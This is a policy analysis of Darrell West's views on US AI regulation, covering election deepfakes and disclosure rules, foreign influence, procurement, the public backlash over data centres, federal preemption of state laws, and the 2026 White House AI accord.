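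Petitioners asked the Federal Election Commission to clarify that its rule against candidates fraudulently misrepresenting their opponents covered AI. Most of the 2,400 public comments the commission received favoured regulation. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule, saying the existing prohibition applied whatever technology a campaign used.

Any disclosure law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. West acknowledged in 2023 that judges had long protected candidates' right to make false claims. Requiring a label is legally safer than banning a fake, and Election Commissioner Shana Broussard told the March 2024 panel that courts would probably uphold a label requirement. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclaimer requirements for political ads by eight votes to one.

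However, the details of a labeling rule affect whether it survives in court. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election content. The case concerned a parody ad that imitated Harris's voice, which Elon Musk had shared on X. California exempted parody only if it carried a label in large type, and the creator showed that the label would have filled his screen. Mendez wrote that most of the law acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", although he let a narrower disclosure rule for audio stand. He struck down the law in August 2025. A short label on paid campaign ads, which is closer to West's proposal, would have a better chance in court.

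### The foreign problem

Two fake videos from the 2026 Senate race in Texas show how far such a label would reach. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico recited his old social media posts and added "So true" to one. The ad carried the words "AI-generated", according to the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a second video appeared, falsely accusing Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated too, and Jessica Brandt linked it to Russia in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its false claims to users.

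A disclosure law would cover the Republican committee, which had already labelled its ad, but it would be almost useless against the Russian operation. Federal law already forbids foreign nationals to spend money on American elections, and people who secretly break that law are unlikely to label their content honestly. A rule requiring AI developers to use watermarks has a similar weakness. The computer scientist Soheil Feizi told the 2024 panel that foreign AI systems would fall outside American law and that bad actors could remove watermarks. They can also add a little noise to a genuine photograph so that a detector classifies it as fake.

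In October 2024 West proposed other ways to deal with foreign governments. He pointed to the Justice Department's indictments of Russians and, as in 2020, suggested treaties modelled on arms control. Indictments can expose an operation, but the people charged usually stay in their own country. West accepted that treaties work only if both sides have a reason to enforce them. They would also be hard to verify, since a government can deny responsibility for a video more easily than it can hide a missile base. The Trump administration has since dismantled federal centres that tracked foreign influence, according to the Brennan Center for Justice.

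Rules for social media companies would reach more foreign content, because the companies can label or remove a video wherever it comes from. Mendez also struck down a California law that imposed such rules, because he found that it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Only Congress can change that statute, so West was right that federal legislation was necessary, though a law on campaign ads would not have been enough.

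### Procurement

Procurement was the part of West's plan that the president could have started without Congress, but the order barely used it against fake content. It asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules only to "consider" taking the eventual labelling guidance into account. A stronger order would have required AI companies to mark their systems' output as a condition of selling to the government. Several of the largest developers want federal customers, and they would often find it simpler to mark output for all customers than to maintain a separate product for the government.

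The administration did use procurement for other purposes. In Brookings' review of the order's first year, to which West did not contribute, Sorelle Friedler described October 2024 purchasing guidance that supported rules requiring agencies to test high-risk systems and reduce discrimination. Cameron Kerry expected the government's rules for its own AI to influence the wider market, because agencies buy AI. Friedler was less sure that agencies would comply, since they could obtain waivers or interpret the rules narrowly.

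Contract terms would have worked best on the large commercial tools that ordinary Americans use, and West's forecasts were partly about ordinary people making fakes. The terms would not have covered open models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's watermark. West also did not say whether a supplier would have to mark only the content it produced for the government or everything its customers made. Only the broader requirement would have affected an election.

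## What has West said about federal AI policy since Biden's order was revoked?

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. West has since argued that a public backlash will push Washington to regulate AI, and that blocking state laws in the meantime would leave the country without rules until it was too late. He has said much less about Trump's individual policies. West's list of his Brookings articles, which runs to January 2026, has no title about the revocation or about the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's programme for speeding up innovation, building data centres and promoting American AI abroad.

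West mentioned the revocation in an article that May and described Biden's order as putting guardrails on AI within the federal government. His description omits the order's reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models, but it fits his 2023 complaint that the order barely applied to private companies.

### The backlash forecast

In May 2025, West thought a public backlash could reverse many of the technology industry's recent gains, as he wrote in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*. Technology executives had just accompanied Trump to the Middle East and won multi-billion-dollar contracts, and Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. West credited Tom Wheeler, whose 2023 book *Techlash* had predicted that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand regulation.

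West argues mostly from history. He says that with cars, television and the internet, advocates promoted the new technology, problems accumulated, the public demanded action and politicians responded with new rules. The internet is an awkward example, because Congress has still not passed the general privacy law that West has wanted for years, despite decades of public concern.

His evidence that the cycle had begun was uneven. He cited a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, and said these crossed party lines. He also pointed to racial bias in facial recognition and to a breach in Rhode Island that may have exposed the health data of hundreds of thousands of people. He said AI systems were inventing facts more often as the technology advanced, but gave no figures. Much of the anger he described was at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the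 cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. DOGE used AI and gained access to sensitive government data, but many people disliked it because it cut jobs and services, so its unpopularity is weak evidence of how they felt about AI.

West also wrote that Sam Altman, who had asked for regulation in 2023, told Congress in May 2025 that there was no need for it. This overstates Altman's position, since he still accepted a light federal framework.

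Surveys from the same spring support West on public opinion. Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center described one in Turner Lee and Anderson (2025), *What experts and the public think about AI*, a TechTank episode without West. In that survey, 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with nearly 60 percent of experts, but both groups wanted more government regulation. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters favoured a role for state and federal regulators.

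The doubts have lasted. AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. This supports West's position better than his own 72 percent figure, since people can have concerns about a technology and still be content with its pace.

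### Data centres

West and Turner Lee wrote about the backlash again in August 2026, in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. They argued that data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, had become "a convenient proxy" for wider worries about jobs, inequality and people's lack of control over the technology. Residents can do little about how a company introduces AI, but they can oppose the local permits that a data centre needs.

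They described a dramatic change in public opinion. In a September 2025 Heatmap poll, 44 percent of respondents supported building data centres and 42 percent opposed it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey the following year, 64 percent did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and only 14 percent were willing to live near one. The polls do not show how many people changed their minds because they asked different questions, and someone could support data centres but want companies to build them more slowly. Semafor's *AI assumes larger role in US elections* reports a Gallup survey that asked another question, in which 70 percent opposed data centres in their own area.

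Politicians' behaviour is more convincing. West and Turner Lee noted that Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, restricted data centres after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology firms. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, endorsed an audit of data centre development. They also cited a *Washington Post* analysis which found that candidates' online posts had turned from mostly positive in 2024 to mostly negative in 2026, and that Republicans were more critical. Levy (2026) likewise reported for the Associated Press, in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, that local opposition had changed the elections and disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies.

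West was right that a backlash was coming, but it has focused on a different target from his. Local authorities can refuse permission for a building, but that doesn't make lending algorithms fairer or protect medical records. West and Turner Lee warned that if more moratoriums slowed construction, this could upset technology firms' finances and, because a few of those firms account for so much of the stock market's gains, hurt the whole economy. In January they had published an article supporting community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises something to the people who live near a project.

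The backlash has not yet produced a general federal law on AI. Campaign money may be one reason, and West's historical cycle leaves it out. Semafor reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs pro-AI candidates, was the largest donor in the midterms at that point.

### Trump's order on state laws

The proposed halt to state enforcement would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, the Senate version, from the Republican Ted Cruz, would have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead".

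Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws and told reporters that AI companies needed a central source of approval, according to Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but this one directed the administration to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold some federal money from them.

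In a TechTank discussion on 2 February 2026, West called the order "fairly narrowly crafted" and said it exempted state rules on data centre permits, land use and social media (Turner Lee and West, 2026, *Tech outlooks for 2026*). He thought Trump had included the exceptions to avoid legal challenges.

That reading is generous, because the order's exceptions applied only to the legislation that White House advisers were to draft for Congress, not to the lawsuits or the funding threats. They covered child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI, but did not mention social media laws as such. Turner Lee was more worried. She pointed out that states could lose money for expanding broadband, and described them as the protectors of "your grandmother's internet" against fraud and scams.

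West had two objections to limiting state regulation. One was that Trump was "trying to repeal federalism", the division of power between Washington and the states, on many subjects at once, including policing, immigration, the use of the National Guard in cities and federal grants. He and the economist William Gale had already warned in *The war over federalism* (Gale and West, 2025) that Trump's expansion of national authority could fundamentally reshape relations between Washington and the states. The title of a 2022 article by West, *Why Federalism Has Become Risky for American Democracy*, suggests that he has not always been so protective of federalism.

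West also objected that if Washington stopped states from regulating AI for three or five years, the tools would by then be part of everything people did online and "almost impossible to regulate". He thought many technology companies would like that.

This fits poorly with the history in his backlash article, where regulation usually comes after a technology has spread and done some damage. Americans had been driving for decades before Congress created a federal car safety regulator in 1966, and the regulator still made cars safer. It is easier to defend a more modest version of West's argument, that late rules can work, but people suffer avoidable harm in the meantime and companies build products and businesses that are expensive to change.

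West also overstated his example of federal inaction in the same episode. Users of Grok, a chatbot made by one of Musk's companies, had been altering photographs to undress women, and West said no national law prohibited this. The 2025 law already made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. His case was better for the platforms, which had no legal duty to remove the images quickly until May 2026.

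### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws affect other states. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favours free markets, cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most large AI companies are based in California, so the institute thinks the bill would have set policy for the whole country, with "one state dictating terms to 49 others".

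West agrees that California's privacy and AI laws become almost a national standard, and said on TechTank that this happens because companies do not want to make a separate product for one state. But he sees this as useful when Congress has not acted, and he expected New York City to become another testing ground under its new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The dispute is partly about whether strict rules from a large state are better than no national rules, since people in other states get protection their own legislators did not provide but can't vote out the Californians who wrote the law.

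The Cato Institute makes a constitutional argument for national rules. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on the length of trains because railways needed a uniform rule. AI services also cross state lines, but a software company can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, while a railway had to break up its trains at the border. The Court has been more tolerant of state laws recently. In 2023, it rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

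There is also a practical argument about competition with China. In March 2026 the White House published a framework of legislative recommendations for Congress. Under the framework, as quoted by City Journal, state laws must not undermine American "global AI dominance". The framework left policing, zoning and procurement to the states. Lawfare reported that it also dropped the explicit funding threats and promised to preserve state powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but considered the change mostly one of wording. West has made no known comment on the framework.

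Opponents reply that federal politicians want to remove state protections before replacing them. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that employers and landlords already use AI in ways that harm workers and tenants, who need protection now. City Journal is much more sympathetic to the White House's aims but called the framework "far too little, far too late", partly because of the backlash. If so, the public anger that West expected to produce federal regulation may also have helped protect state laws.

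West accepts national rules in principle. He had already asked for uniform rules on self-driving cars and suggested a federal AI agency. He seems to object mainly to overriding state laws when Congress has nothing to replace them with. On TechTank, he repeated his call for a national privacy law, though he admitted that it would not solve every problem he and Turner Lee had discussed. He did not say whether such a law should override stronger state laws.

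### Existential risk and the White House accord

In September 2026 the debate in Washington turned to whether AI could threaten human survival. West hosted Wheeler and Bill Galston, a Brookings scholar of politics, on TechTank to discuss the danger and current proposals for dealing with it (West, Wheeler and Galston (2026), *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, transcript dated 21 September). Hosting the discussion does not show what West thinks of the risk or of any proposal. That month Brookings also published a collection on the subject, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), whose summary credits "scholars from across Brookings" without naming West.

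West and Turner Lee wrote in August that AI had become "an existential threat for many individuals", referring to people's fears of losing their jobs and being left behind, not to human extinction. West's clearest known statement on extinction is still his 2020 remark that Musk's warnings about AI were overblown.

On 29 September Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

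A week later, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the agreement left the companies free to decide how much oversight they would face. He had already made a broader case for regulating the most advanced AI in the public interest in Wheeler (2026), *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published the opposite view. Howell (2026) argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should find solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians.

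The administration has since made the accord more specific. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. This partly answers Wheeler, but the commitments are still voluntary, and companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

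As far as is known, West has not taken a public position on the accord. Outside audits resemble the third-party tests of language models that he asked for in 2023, but he also wanted the testers to publish their results.

### Changes since 2023

West still worries most about privacy, bias and lack of transparency, and he still favours disclosure. In 2023 he wanted companies to tell people when AI had made something. In February 2026 he wanted shops that use facial recognition to tell their customers, and thought the public should also pay attention to how long shops keep the images.

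West has become more worried about the federal government itself. His 2023 commentary on Biden's order was mainly about election disinformation. By 2025 he was writing about DOGE's access to Americans' data, and in 2026 he feared that immigration agents were using facial recognition to identify and intimidate protesters. He also writes more about work. He had mentioned job losses in 2023, but in July 2026 *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments* (West, 2026) discussed how AI agents and robots were changing jobs and society's obligations to workers.

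West has also changed his mind about where new rules are likely to come from. In 2023 he suggested a new federal agency, but he did not repeat the suggestion in the backlash article or on TechTank in February 2026. He still wants Congress to act, but he now expects that voters will have to force it to. In the meantime, he looks to states and cities for rules.
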